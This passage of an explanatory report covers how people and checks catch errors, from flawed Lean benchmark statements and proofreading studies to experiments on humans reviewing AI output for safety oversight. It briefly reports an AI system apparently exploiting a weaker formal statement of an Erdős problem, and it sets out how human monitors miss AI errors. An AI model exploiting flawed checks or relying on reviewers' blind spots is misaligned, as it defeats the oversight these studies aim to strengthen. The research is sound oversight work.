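Errors of this kind are also common in the problem sets that developers use to test theorem-proving models. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identifies 16 unprovable statements in one popular set, as well as others that simplified the original goal. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five sets and their variants. The checks produced 398 findings, each with a computer-checked certificate that something was wrong. Many other warnings concerned Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers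 and 2/0 is 0. The paper also mentions a formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that mistakenly required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

Proof attempts can expose such mistakes. The maintainers of the DeepMind collection regularly have a theorem-proving system try to prove and disprove its statements, and they find that successful attempts mainly reveal errors in the statements. They also test new definitions by proving simple facts that should follow from them. A definition of "prime", for instance, should make 7 prime but not 1. Language models can help with the reading, but they raise many false alarms. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of known errors, but only 24% of its flags were right.

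In November 2025, an AI system proved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, that someone first had to confirm the formal statement. Later accounts disagree about what was wrong with that statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the system exploited a weaker problem than Erdős had intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement had an unintended extra assumption, but the proof never used it. An unused assumption does no harm because the same proof works without it, so checking which assumptions a proof uses can show whether an extra one matters.

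Reviewing a statement can also take a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages, now has a Lean version whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. In the Xena post, the writer says he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

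A reviewer can also easily go wrong by assuming that if the Lean code passes its check, it covers the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more.

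### Outputs without this structure

These checks need an exact relation that correct outputs satisfy and wrong ones are likely to break. Some ordinary documents contain a few such relations. In a table with row and column totals, a single wrong entry causes a mismatch in one row and one column, which together show where it is. But two errors in the same row can cancel out in the row total, and the paragraph that interprets the table has no totals to check.

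Computer programs have this structure only if someone writes an exact specification. A formal proof could then show that a discount function follows its rule for every possible order. But if the specification wrongly leaves out orders of exactly $100, the proof will confirm the wrong function.

Summaries, legal arguments, medical advice and most research reports have no such relation that could be used to test the whole text. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, but checks using remainders or random vectors can't detect that a summary has reversed the source's meaning or left out its main reservation. To find those errors, a reviewer still has to compare the text with its source and notice the difference.

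## Laboratory studies of people checking text and numbers

Psychologists have measured how often people notice small errors in text and data, usually by planting the errors. They often report the miss rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate. Many of these experiments used students and short tasks, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to a professional who reviews reports all day. The differences between kinds of error and between ways of checking are more likely to apply.

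### Misspellings that keep the look of a word

Haber and Schindler (1981) and Monk and Hulme (1983) asked people to read passages carefully for meaning and mark any misspellings. Half the misspellings kept the outline of the word, meaning its pattern of tall letters, short letters and letters with tails. For example, "tesf" has the same outline as "test" because f and t are both tall, but "tesc" doesn't because c is short. Larson, in *The Science of Word Recognition*, reports that people in both studies were about twice as likely to miss a misspelling that kept the outline. In Haber and Schindler's experiment, people missed 13% of those misspellings and 7% of the others.

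The experiments had changed two things at once, since f both preserves the word's outline better than c does and looks more like t. The results looked like evidence that people recognise words by their outlines, but they could also have come from the similarity of the letters. Paap, Newsome and Noel (1984) separated the two by testing all four combinations of outline and letter similarity. The table shows their miss rates, with misspellings of "than" as examples.

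| | New letter resembles the old one | New letter looks different |
|---|---|---|
| Outline kept | tban, 15% | tdan, 8% |
| Outline broken | tnan, 19% | tman, 10% |

People missed an average of 17% of the misspellings when the wrong letter looked like the correct one and 9% when it didn't. They missed slightly more of the misspellings that changed the word's outline, although the difference was not statistically reliable. Larson concludes that people recognise words from their letters, and that similar letters explain the earlier results.

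"Tnan" was the hardest of the four errors to spot, although the outline theory predicts that it would be easy. Anyone who plants errors to test reviewers should therefore measure how hard those errors are to see. The experiments didn't test digits, but 7 and 1 also look alike, which might make it harder for someone comparing a copy with the original to notice that 48,270,136 has become 48,210,136.

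Even in the hardest condition, readers caught 81% of the misspellings. They could recognize "tnan" as an error without knowing anything about the passage. A wrong date or total doesn't look wrong in itself, so readers probably catch a smaller share of factual errors.

### Repeated, missing and swapped words

People can find it much harder to notice an error when every word is spelled correctly. Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2019) showed people 36 sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet", either correct or with a word repeated or missing, and asked after each one whether anything was wrong with it. They mixed in 72 other sentences with ordinary comprehension questions so that people would read fairly naturally.

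The table combines the miss rates in the Psychonomic Society's *Seeing not just any evil*, which summarizes that experiment, with a result for swapped words from Huang and Staub (2021). Their review, *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions*, includes their own similar experiments.

| Error | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated "the" | jumped off the the swing | 54% |
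| Missing "the" | jumped off swing | 33% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | The boy on sat the school bus | About 14% |
| Repeated noun | jumped off the swing swing | 10% |

The false alarm rate on correct sentences was only 4%, so people were not just answering at random.

Readers often skip short words, so they might have missed the second "the" because they never looked at it. The researchers tested this by tracking readers' eye movements. Even people who looked directly at both copies noticed the repetition only 66% of the time, compared with 34% to 45% for those who skipped at least one.

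Readers slowed down when they noticed a repeated "the" or a pair of swapped words. When they missed the error, their eyes moved as they would over a correct sentence, with no detectable pause. However, when a word was left out, readers spent longer on the next noun even if they reported no error, though this may have had another cause. A record showing that a reviewer read every page at a normal speed is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer noticed the errors.

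Slower adult readers caught somewhat more repetitions and swaps, but the correlations were weak, at 0.26 and 0.34. In a study of 17 children aged seven and eight, slow reading didn't help. The children often looked at both copies of a repeated "the", but reported an error in 18% of the sentences with a repetition and 17% of the correct ones.

Huang and Staub favour the explanation that readers work out what the writer probably meant. In this account, which Gibson and colleagues (2013) developed, a reader weighs how likely someone is to mean a sentence against how easily it could have turned into the words on the page:

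P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended).

People who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often conclude that the daughter received the candle, because a writer could easily leave out "to". They are less likely to correct "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" by dropping "to", since few writers would add it by accident. People also made fewer of these corrections when many of the other sentences they read were implausible.

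Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2018) offer a competing explanation, that readers process neighbouring words at the same time and sometimes lose track of their order. Huang and Staub object that this doesn't explain why readers overlook missing words. In a preliminary experiment, they showed the words one at a time, which fixed their order, and people still missed about 20% of the swaps.

If readers do correct sentences in this way, they are most likely to overlook an error when the intended meaning seems obvious. Overlooking a repeated "the" does little harm, but mentally supplying a "not" that a contract lacks could do a lot. The experiments provide less evidence about fluent sentences that state a wrong fact. The wording of such a sentence needs no correction, so a reader can find the error only by knowing the fact or looking it up.

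### Comparing entries by eye or typing them twice

People who check copied data by eye miss errors even when they have the correct values in front of them. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to three ways of entering data from 30 paper sheets. Each sheet had an identification number, the person's sex and the answers to 40 questions, for a total of 1,260 entries. One group typed the data once. A second group also compared the entries on the screen with the paper sheets. The third group typed everything twice, and the computer flagged mismatches for them to correct.

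The students who checked by eye left 2,958% more errors (about 30 times as many) than those who typed the data twice, known as double entry. Students who checked by eye did not do significantly better than those who didn't check at all. On average, students left about 12 errors without checking, 11 after checking by eye and fewer than one after double entry. Checking by eye took 25% longer than typing the data once, and double entry took another 28% on top of that.

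A few wrong entries can also spoil an analysis. Two thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a questionnaire's items go together. Some were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

A range check rejects impossible values but misses wrong values within the allowed range. If a question allows answers from 1 to 5, a 4 typed in place of a 2 passes. Of the nine students who made the most serious errors, seven typed no more than three values outside the allowed range, so a range check would have left most of their mistakes in place. It would have exposed the errors of the other two, who had entered two questionnaires in the wrong order and produced about 130 impossible values each.

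Double entry, in which data are typed twice and a computer flags any mismatch, is a simple form of independent recomputation. Suppose a typist gets 1% of entries wrong, and errors on the second pass are independent of those on the first. Both entries will be wrong about once in 10,000 times, but the error goes undetected only if they are wrong in the same way. If a question has five possible answers and the four wrong ones are equally likely, that happens about once in 40,000 times. The computer flags the other errors, which affect about 2% of entries.

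The computer can detect a plausible wrong entry as easily as an obvious one, because it compares each entry with a second entry and not with what someone expects to see. But the two entries can match and both be wrong if they share a cause of error, such as illegible handwriting or a misunderstood instruction.

Double entry can also fail when people correct the mismatches it finds. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in the typed entries from 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again the most accurate method, ahead of checking by eye, reading aloud with a partner and reading aloud alone. But whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made the two sets of entries match each other instead of the paper data sheet, which sometimes added a new error.

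Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches. A reviewer who recalculates a total and gets a different answer is also tempted to change one number to match the other. It is safer to check the source to find out which number is wrong.

Double entry seems to help less in professional work. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 papers published from 1978 to 2008. The pooled error rate was 0.29% for data typed once and 0.14% for data typed twice, a twofold rather than thirtyfold difference. These figures come mostly from different databases, and some of the single-entry systems also ran automatic checks, so the comparison is less direct than in the student experiments.

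The same review found a much higher error rate, 6.57%, when people extracted data from medical records. If someone misreads a diagnosis and writes the wrong one on a form, typing the form twice will produce two matching copies of the mistake. To catch it, a second person has to read the medical record without seeing the first person's answer.

### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

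In many laboratory tests, people see errors often enough to expect them, but in ordinary work a reviewer may see a hundred correct outputs for every wrong one. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) studied the effect of rarity by having people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

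If reviewers respond the same way, a test with errors in half of the outputs will overstate their detection rate in ordinary work. A team that used the test's rate to calculate its sample size would review too few outputs.

The effect extends beyond students. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, who look for very rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers for every 1,000 women.

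As targets become rare, people miss them more often and usually raise fewer false alarms. The usual explanation is that people start to demand more evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory calls this evidence threshold the criterion and distinguishes it from sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other things. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) say in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that earlier research consistently found mainly a change in criterion.

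People also stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence that they look at fewer objects in each image. A newer explanation, from *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, is that their attention drifts more often when there is little to find.

These explanations suggest different remedies. A reviewer with a strict criterion may have seen something odd and let it pass, so asking reviewers to report weaker doubts as well could help. That won't help a reviewer who never saw the error because they stopped early or weren't paying attention.

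Feedback also influences the effect, because people learn from it how rare the targets are. Caruso and colleagues cite a comparison of two similar studies in which the effect was stronger when people learned after each answer whether they were right. In an experiment on spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Reviewers who seldom find out what they missed may therefore be affected less than the laboratory figures suggest.

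### Remedies that failed and remedies that helped

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the effect, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at did not make their searches more thorough. The effect also persisted when researchers made people wait before answering or showed them half of the items at a time. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Studies in which two people searched the same images have had conflicting results.

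The effect did disappear when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But people then had to pick something in every image, including the great majority without a target. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned.

The first question might still suit a reviewer of reports. The reviewer could mark the most doubtful figure in each report, and a colleague could recompute it whether or not the reviewer thought it was wrong. A false alarm would lead to only one unnecessary recomputation. None of these experiments tested this on reports, and a near-miss error may not be the figure that looks most doubtful.

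Incentives can help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, although rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

The best-known successful remedy is to show people more targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven changes Wolfe and colleagues tried in the search task improved the detection of rare targets. For that change, they inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common and told people after each answer whether they were right. This also increased false alarms.

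### Planted targets

Airports already insert known targets into ordinary work. In a system called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, a computer adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. The system's main purpose has been training and monitoring. Supervisors use the results for both, and screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues think the planted images might also directly help screeners find real threats.

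In a laboratory study, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. In the basic task, 10% of 250 displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback. In another version, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among the 250, each containing a T that the computer circled after the student answered. Students found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays in this version, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. A single block of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T, worked about as well.

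The lack of extra false alarms is encouraging, but a T is easy to identify once someone looks at it. False alarms are more likely with an ambiguous shape in a suitcase or a debatable claim in a report.

The students also took longer to decide that a display had no target, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8, which suggested that they were searching more thoroughly. A later eye-tracking experiment did not support this explanation, because planted targets did not change how many items people inspected. The planted targets instead drew people's attention towards items that resembled them.

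In another experiment, people searched for two targets, T and O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were Ts and how many were Os. People improved more at finding whichever target the researchers planted more often, with little sign that practice with one helped with the other. If a team plants only wrong totals, its reviewers may get better at finding wrong totals but not reversed quotations. The planted errors need to cover the kinds of error the team wants to find.

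Planted errors may also need to be numerous. Becker and colleagues concluded from a final experiment that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Their first experiment added 50 planted targets to 25 real ones, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A team that plants one error in every thousand outputs would hardly change how often its reviewers expect errors, and would wait a long time for a useful estimate of their detection rate.

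Planting many errors makes that estimate harder to interpret, because reviewers may do worse once the planted errors stop. The solution is to keep planting them at a steady rate during ordinary work, as airports do, and to remove them before anyone uses the outputs. Planting errors also takes time that could go to a second review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

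## Experiments with people reviewing AI output

Participants in these laboratory studies had little reason to trust or distrust whoever had made the errors. But reviewers of AI output usually know the AI's reputation and often see an argument for its answer, and both can affect whether they reject the answer.

### A wrong grade from an AI or a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested the effect of reputation on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work graded 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the student's five answers as right or wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, one was right and the work deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the others that an AI had. The teachers then gave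 their own grades.

| Error in the grade shown | Fair grade | Average points off, "colleague" | Average points off, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the 5 alone would be 3 points off, so on average the teachers removed only about half of the harsh error. They removed less of it when they thought the grade came from an AI. The difference was 0.2 points (14%), or 0.3 points (22%) after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and regions. The label made no reliable difference for the lenient error, though teachers ended up further from the fair grade under either label.

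Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, but the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. The researchers suggest that people see strictness as a sign of competence. If so, a severe tone is another surface feature that can help a wrong output pass review.

Anyone could find the harsh grade by counting the ticks on the list, so the experiment measured whether teachers would overrule an obvious error, not a near miss. Reviewers of near misses have to find the error before they can decide whether to overrule it. If they notice 30% of near misses and overrule 80% of those, they correct 24%.

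### Doctors and wrong advice

A plausible wrong diagnosis is closer to a near miss, because nothing on the page contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group.

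NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT and that those who got flawed advice scored significantly lower. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports a score of 84.9% with error-free advice and a drop of 14 percentage points with flawed advice. Because the trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice, part of the drop may reflect help that the flawed-advice group never received rather than harm from the errors.

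*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment with results broken down by experience. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
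|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy to well below its starting level.

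Doctors did better with a natural error in a document. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* includes an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each edited that draft, and five removed the false treatment. The least experienced doctor did not. That is a detection rate of 83%, but with only six readings of a single error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to over 99%.

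The same audit found six omissions. When the six doctors wrote those notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, so many of the doctors might not have considered the omissions errors. *For the record*, a review of voice-based note-taking, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to find.

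Records of reviewers' edits can't replace such audits. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often changed names, doses and details of tests. Near misses in these details would do harm, so it is good that clinicians check them, but a record of their edits includes only the errors they caught.

People do not always defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Telling every reviewer to trust the AI less could therefore lead those who already trust it too little to raise more false alarms.

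### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learn that an assistant is unreliable only if someone tells them the right answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. The questions were hard, and an earlier group had got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, so its errors were deliberate. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

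When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to follow the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, but the difference was not reliable.

Feedback taught people about the chatbot's track record, not how to spot its errors. In the first experiment, some people heard the chatbot argue for a wrong answer after four correct ones in a row. They had been unsure of the answer to begin with, and they followed the chatbot more often than chance. Someone who reviews a good model's output is in the same position, because the near miss comes after a long run of correct outputs. Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A reviewer who overlooks near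 misses doesn't see that evidence.

Arguments for true answers were more persuasive than arguments for false ones only when people were very confident in their first answer. This is a reason to have reviewers who know the subject check outputs, although the experiment varied people's confidence on quiz questions, not their expertise.

### What help does when the model is wrong

Developers have tried to help reviewers by having a second model point out mistakes. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for code and tested it on programs containing bugs that people had inserted. According to Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) in *Human-AI Complementarity*, the critic outperformed individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. They add that a critic that lists more real problems also lists more imaginary ones, which is the usual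 trade-off between detection rate and false alarm rate.

Later experiments tried other kinds of help and looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong. The largest, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The most common answer among three people counted as the group's answer.

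Some people worked unaided. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. In a third arrangement, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% unaided, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

The results differ when the questions are sorted by whether the model got them right on its own. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidate answers. On the questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. The table converts the results to counts per 1,000 questions.

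| Help | Compared with | People right, model wrong | People wrong, model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 127 | 155 |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 71 | 107 |
| None | Gemini | 132 | 142 |
| Smaller questions | Gemini | 80 | 69 |

With help, people made fewer mistakes where the model was right and more where it was wrong, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. That could be acceptable to someone who only wants good answers, but it is bad for a developer who pays people to catch the model's errors, because the number of errors they could correct fell by about 40% in both comparisons.

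Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they do not show that the help caused the changes. They tried each kind of help with only one model, so the method's effect can't be separated from the model's. They also sorted the questions using answers the models gave when working alone, which may not have been the advice people saw.

When people reviewed detailed plans for AI agents without help, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones. That fell to 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. This rise in misses and drop in false alarms is similar to what happens when targets become rare.

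Including the right answer among the options people saw did not help much either. Sometimes the model's first choice was wrong but another of its candidates was right. In those cases, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying models, and 16% of the time on a set about values. They didn't know which candidate the model had ranked first, so they can't simply have followed its ranking. The model's reasons for the wrong answers may have been more convincing.

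### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing the model's answer makes people repeat its errors, an obvious response is to ask them to answer before they see it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments on AI-assisted decisions in which this reduced over-reliance, and Shi and colleagues propose testing it in AI oversight.

The unaided groups in Shi and colleagues' study, who answered independently of Sonnet, were right on about 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong and wrong on about 24% of those it got right. If a reviewer with those rates checked 1,000 outputs from a model that is wrong 5% of the time, they would have the right answer for about 18 of the 50 errors but would also disagree with about 225 correct outputs. Independent recomputation works well for typing or arithmetic because the second answer is nearly always right, but on hard questions it is limited by the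 reviewer's own accuracy.

Answering first is also not enough if people can change their answer afterwards. Everyone in the chatbot experiments had answered first, and the chatbot that was always wrong still persuaded nearly half of them when they got no feedback.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) saw something similar when people had more time and better resources. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability.

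Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. They answered 73% to 74% of the questions correctly, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer without research. One participant, who had found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. This is a particular risk with near-miss errors, because most of a near-miss answer is true. Suppose a reviewer is 75% sure of an answer, and a wrong answer would contain nine true claims and one false one. The reviewer checks three of the ten claims at random and finds that all three are true. A wrong answer would pass that check 70% of the time, so the reviewer should now be about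 81% sure (0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7)). The three confirmations justify much less extra confidence than they might seem to.

Neither experiment compared people who answered first with people who did not, or separated near misses from obvious errors, so the effect of answering first on near misses is untested. If raters do answer first, someone else should resolve any mismatch, as with double entry.

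### Evidence without a verdict

Showing reviewers the evidence and hiding the AI's conclusion is the best-supported change to what they see. Jain and colleagues tested this on sentences that Gemini had written for users, so the errors were natural. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups. They focused on 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was low and people were, on average, more accurate than it was.

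People judged about 69% of these sentences correctly without help. Showing them only the search results and quotations raised this to 73%, the only reliable improvement among the nine kinds of help. Where the assistant's verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where its verdict was wrong, accuracy did not fall. It was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, which is not a reliable difference.

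Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts brought people's accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than they had without help, even though they had read several warnings that it could mislead them.

These figures combine the assistant's two possible errors, approving a false sentence and rejecting a true one, so they are not detection and false alarm rates. A team that wants to know whether evidence helps its raters catch errors would have to score false and true sentences separately. It would also have to separate near misses from other errors, which Jain and colleagues did not do.

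The benefit didn't last into a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence then gave no reliable improvement on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A team that adopts this kind of help should keep checking whether its reviewers do better with it than without it.

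Jain and colleagues also let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave people the rest. With evidence and majority votes, the combination reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that went to people. More than half of its errors were in the group it was confident about, which people never saw, so people should check a random sample of that group too.

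### Arguments for both sides

Another way to keep people from settling on one answer is to show them arguments for each. In *Confirmation bias*, the longer version of their paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which 192 people each answered four two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of the people first read the model's arguments for both answers.

People who read both arguments got 73% right and the others got 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The model alone got 75%. On the questions where the model's own guess was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, so they missed fewer errors. This result came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

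The drawback was that people who had read both arguments became more doubtful in general. They moved less towards the model's guess, and their stated probabilities were less accurate. The researchers found no reliable sign that the smaller shift depended on whether the guess was right. Reading both sides may have made people readier to reject any answer, in which case they would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

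Jain and colleagues included a similar arrangement, in which one AI analysis argued that a sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not. The paired analyses neither helped where the assistant was right nor hurt where it was wrong, and people may have ignored them.

GPT-3.5's replies also helped people find the right answer in ways that a newer model's might not. In 40 of the 72 conversations where people got the right answer despite a wrong guess, they had caught the model contradicting itself, combined what it told them in different replies, or both. A near-miss error in an otherwise consistent document leaves fewer contradictions to find. Someone also has to know which two answers to argue for. "Is this report correct?" has no obvious rival answer, and anyone who can ask "Is this total 4,120 or 4,210?" has already found the place the reviewer needs to check.

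### Telling reviewers what to check

An AI can suggest where the reviewer should look instead of arguing for an answer. Half of the freelancers who researched legal and medical questions also got six guiding questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them evaluate its answer. The group with this guidance got 73% right, and the group without it got 74%. In the first of two waves of participants, the group with guidance did significantly worse.

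Poor guidance is a likely reason. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its guiding questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the guiding questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. This weakness is natural when a model guides the review of its own work, since a model that could locate its error might not have made it.

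The smaller questions in Shi and colleagues' study were also meant to direct people's effort to the doubtful parts. But on a set of cultural knowledge questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions and left none open in 86.5% of sessions. People mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

Neither experiment tested the instruction that seems best suited to near misses, which is to have the reviewer recompute one named part of the output without seeing the AI's version. For example, a rater might get the rows of a table and work out one total. The share of errors caught would depend on how often the named part contains the error, and false alarms would come from the rater's own mistakes. Choosing the part at random or from a record of past errors would avoid relying on the model's assessment of its own work. Because neither experiment measured the catch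 rate or the false alarm rate, the case for this instruction rests on arithmetic and on double entry.

### Warnings and bonuses

Most of these experiments included a warning about AI errors, but the effect of warnings on detection is hard to establish. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had received information about AI errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. Among the people who had noticed errors, the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. These figures are self-reports, so they don't show whether people caught a particular error or how often they mistook correct output for an error.

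Rigissa Megalokonomou, a researcher on the experiment with Greek teachers, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough. She recommends showing them how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing training along these lines, but the experiment did not test such training.

Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 was the only one that varied pay. They told some people that they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI became more accurate by imitating their way of questioning the model. Those people did no better than the others. The bonus was small and didn't depend on their own answers, so this is weak evidence about whether paying raters for the errors they find would help.

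### Planted errors with feedback

When errors are planted, someone knows the right answer, so a team can give the kind of feedback that people needed in the chatbot experiments. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, used planted errors in a programming course in New Zealand, where 917 students wrote prompts that asked an AI for short programs. If the AI's program failed any of a set of hidden tests, the student saw it unchanged. If it passed, a second AI step inserted a small bug. In one example, the inner loop of a sorting program started from the wrong position.

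Students edited the code directly more often for planted bugs than for natural failures, where they more often rewrote the prompt, for instance to clarify a requirement. They also succeeded more often on their next attempt after a planted bug. Many of the natural failures were programs that did the wrong task, while the planted bugs were local errors in programs that did the right one. Students saw a planted bug only after they had written a good enough prompt, which may explain part of their higher success.

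The students could see which tests had failed, so the comparison measures repair, not detection. In their written reflections, students described a more careful attitude to checking, but the study did not test whether they later caught more errors without failed tests to alert them.

This system chose its bugs by keeping the first altered program that ran but failed a test, and it discarded any that passed every test. Some of the discarded programs may have been harmless, but any that contained a real bug were near misses for anyone who relies on those tests. A team that plants errors for raters will overestimate how well its existing checks work if it keeps only the errors those checks can catch. A person who knows the intended behaviour should confirm each planted error instead.

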